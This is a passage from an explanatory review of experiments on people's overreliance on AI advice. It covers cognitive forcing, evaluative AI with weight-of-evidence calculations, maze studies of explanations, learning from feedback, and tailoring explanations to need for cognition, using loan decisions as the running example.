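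One study analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was correct for 75% of the meals, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately. Others were given "forcing" designs, which made them decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

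| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse when the suggestion was wrong than they would have alone. It also did not improve their overall performance. One meal in four had a wrong suggestion, so the averages imply that people found the right ingredient in about 67% of the other meals with forcing and 72% without it, which means they rejected more good advice along with the bad. This tradeoff would be worthwhile where accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in medicine.

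Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI's suggestions were wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may well choose the wrong one. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 50 applicants would also add 25 minutes to a loan officer's day, and the experiment found no significant difference between waiting and the other two designs.

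Having people decide before they see the AI's answer does not by itself prevent over-trust. Everyone in He and colleagues' loan experiment decided first, but those who used the language-model agent still abandoned most of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

### Evidence on both sides instead of a recommendation

Cognitive forcing delays the AI's recommendation, while evaluative AI, which Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), would often remove it. The user considers a hypothesis, such as "this applicant will repay", and the system presents the evidence for and against it. The user can test the opposite hypothesis the same way before deciding. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates this approach for skin cancer diagnosis. Its software detects visual concepts in an image and shows which count for or against each possible diagnosis.

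Both that tool and the main experiment on the idea measure evidence with a formula called the weight of evidence:

$$w=\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}.$$

The weight of evidence compares how common a fact $e$ is when the hypothesis $h$ is true and when it is false. Suppose again that the loan model's four scores are the true probabilities of repayment. Of the people who repay, 60% have a high income, compared with 40% of those who don't, so a high income has a weight of +0.41. The percentages are reversed for a recent loan, so its weight is −0.41. A system that added these two weights would rate an applicant with both as equally likely to repay or not.

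But this applicant has a high income, and among high earners a recent loan is more common in those who repay (58%) than in those who don't (38%). The loan's weight is then +0.44, which added to the 0.41 for income gives 0.85, or the correct probability of 0.70. The system must therefore calculate each weight given the facts already counted. If it counts the loan first, the loan becomes evidence against repayment (−0.41) and income becomes much stronger evidence for it (+1.25). A list of pros and cons can therefore mislead a reader just as a list of attributions can.

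Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared this approach with giving people a recommendation and an explanation, or an explanation alone. People who saw evidence on both sides made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people in the other two conditions, though they were slightly more likely than those given a recommendation to reject the AI's view when it was right. This is a better result than cognitive forcing achieved, because overall accuracy improved. The question isn't settled, because a dialogue inspired by the same idea produced no significant improvement in He and colleagues' study. However, that dialogue still gave a recommendation, so it tested the idea less fully.

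Evaluative AI takes more effort to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation, and that evaluative AI suits experts who have time to explore and are accountable for the outcome. Miller's own paper acknowledges that recommendations may be the best way to improve decisions made at scale. An officer could weigh both sides of a disputed refusal, but probably not of hundreds of routine applications.

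### Making wrong advice cheaper to detect

Perhaps people accept AI advice unchecked because checking takes too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Checking is worthwhile when an explanation makes it much easier than doing the task alone, and when a right answer is valuable. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to read it.

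Five studies with 731 participants tested this using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small mazes, which people can easily solve themselves, the path made no difference to overreliance. In large mazes, it reduced overreliance by 1.74 on the scale of the team's statistical model (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). The result for medium mazes was uncertain, with an interval from −0.31 to 2.08.

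The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the AI described the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace it through the maze themselves, and overreliance was no lower than without an explanation. In a small exploratory study, the software turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

In a study with 114 participants, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Experiments with low-paid online participants may therefore overstate how often a professional would accept bad advice, although an officer with a daily quota has incentives to hurry.

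These maze experiments are the clearest demonstrations that an ordinary explanation can reduce overreliance without forcing people to think. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, while a SHAP chart can't prove that a loan applicant will repay. The simulated AI's explanations also revealed its mistakes, since every wrong exit came with an impossible path. A real model's wrong answer can come with plausible reasons. And software that can recognise an illegal step and colour it blue could reject the answer without a person's help.

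The principle is still useful where part of a decision has a definite right answer, such as the income that the loan-processing agent misread on a bank statement. A screen showing the statement beside the recorded figure would let an officer find the mistake in seconds.

### Learning from results

In most experiments, participants never find out whether the AI was right, so they can't learn when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues examined whether this explains some of the disappointing results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026). They re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, without practice.

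The team measured synergy in standard deviations. Synergy is the difference between the performance of people working with an AI and that of the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. This is a harder standard to meet than Haag's, which compared advice with an explanation to advice without one.

| Conditions with explanations | Number of effects | Estimated synergy (95% credible interval) |
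|---|---|---|
| With feedback on results | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference in conditions without explanations. A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. If an officer repeatedly learns that refusals based mainly on a short credit history were wrong, the officer can use the chart as a warning.

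This pattern is promising but does not yet demonstrate an effect of feedback. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on few results, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

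Feedback is harder to provide in lending than in a laboratory. A borrower may take years to default, and by then the lender may have replaced the model. The lender also never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so officers would get feedback only on approvals. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A lender could avoid the delay by training its officers on old cases with known outcomes, but those cases would also include only applicants it had approved.

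### Does it help to adapt explanations to the user?

Different people might need different remedies. Most of the research on this uses a trait called need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. A short questionnaire measures it by asking, for example, whether the person prefers complex problems to simple ones. It isn't a good measure of differences in cognitive ability.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition. Forcing significantly reduced how often these people accepted the AI's wrong ingredient, from 77% to 57% of cases. The drop among the others, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant, but this difference in significance doesn't show that the groups responded differently. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion, from 8% to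 29% and from 9% to 26%. The gap between the groups was wider for the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Other experiments don't confirm the pattern. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations in their large mazes, though they had expected it to. In medium-sized mazes, an unplanned analysis suggested that explanations made more difference to people with low need for cognition.

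Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested 288 people on loan applications. Participants worked alone, with an AI's advice, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation (similar cases, SHAP values, rules or counterfactuals). Among those who saw explanations, people with a high and a low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = 0.47). Both groups ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may matter less when a task is complex.

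Cau and Spano's study also shows a problem with adapting more selectively. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective forcing designs only when they are likely to improve the decision, based partly on how uncertain the AI is. This would save time and annoy people less. In Cau and Spano's eight test cases, however, the AI was right in two of the four where it reported high confidence and three of the four where it reported low confidence. The researchers had chosen the cases to include many errors, so these proportions don't describe the model in general. Still, the odds that people agreed with the AI were more than three times as high when its confidence was high. A system that interrupted people only when the AI reported low confidence would not have interrupted them for two of its three mistakes, the two they were most inclined to accept.

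There is some reason to adapt explanations to people's expertise, but expertise in AI is different from expertise in the task. Cau and Spano cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which attributions helped in more ways, including with understanding and well-judged trust, when people knew something about the subject of the decision. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed also misread SHAP charts, so technical knowledge does not guarantee a correct reading. Xuan and colleagues tested only laypeople and expect the limits that matter to vary with expertise, so a version of their system for analysts would need different warnings.

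None of these experiments tested whether people make better decisions when explanations are matched to their motivation or expertise than when everyone receives the same version. A fair test would also give some participants a version intended for someone else, because a new design may be better for everybody. For now, a lender has better evidence for adapting an explanation to an officer's question, as the Explanation Navigator does, than for adapting it to the officer's personality.
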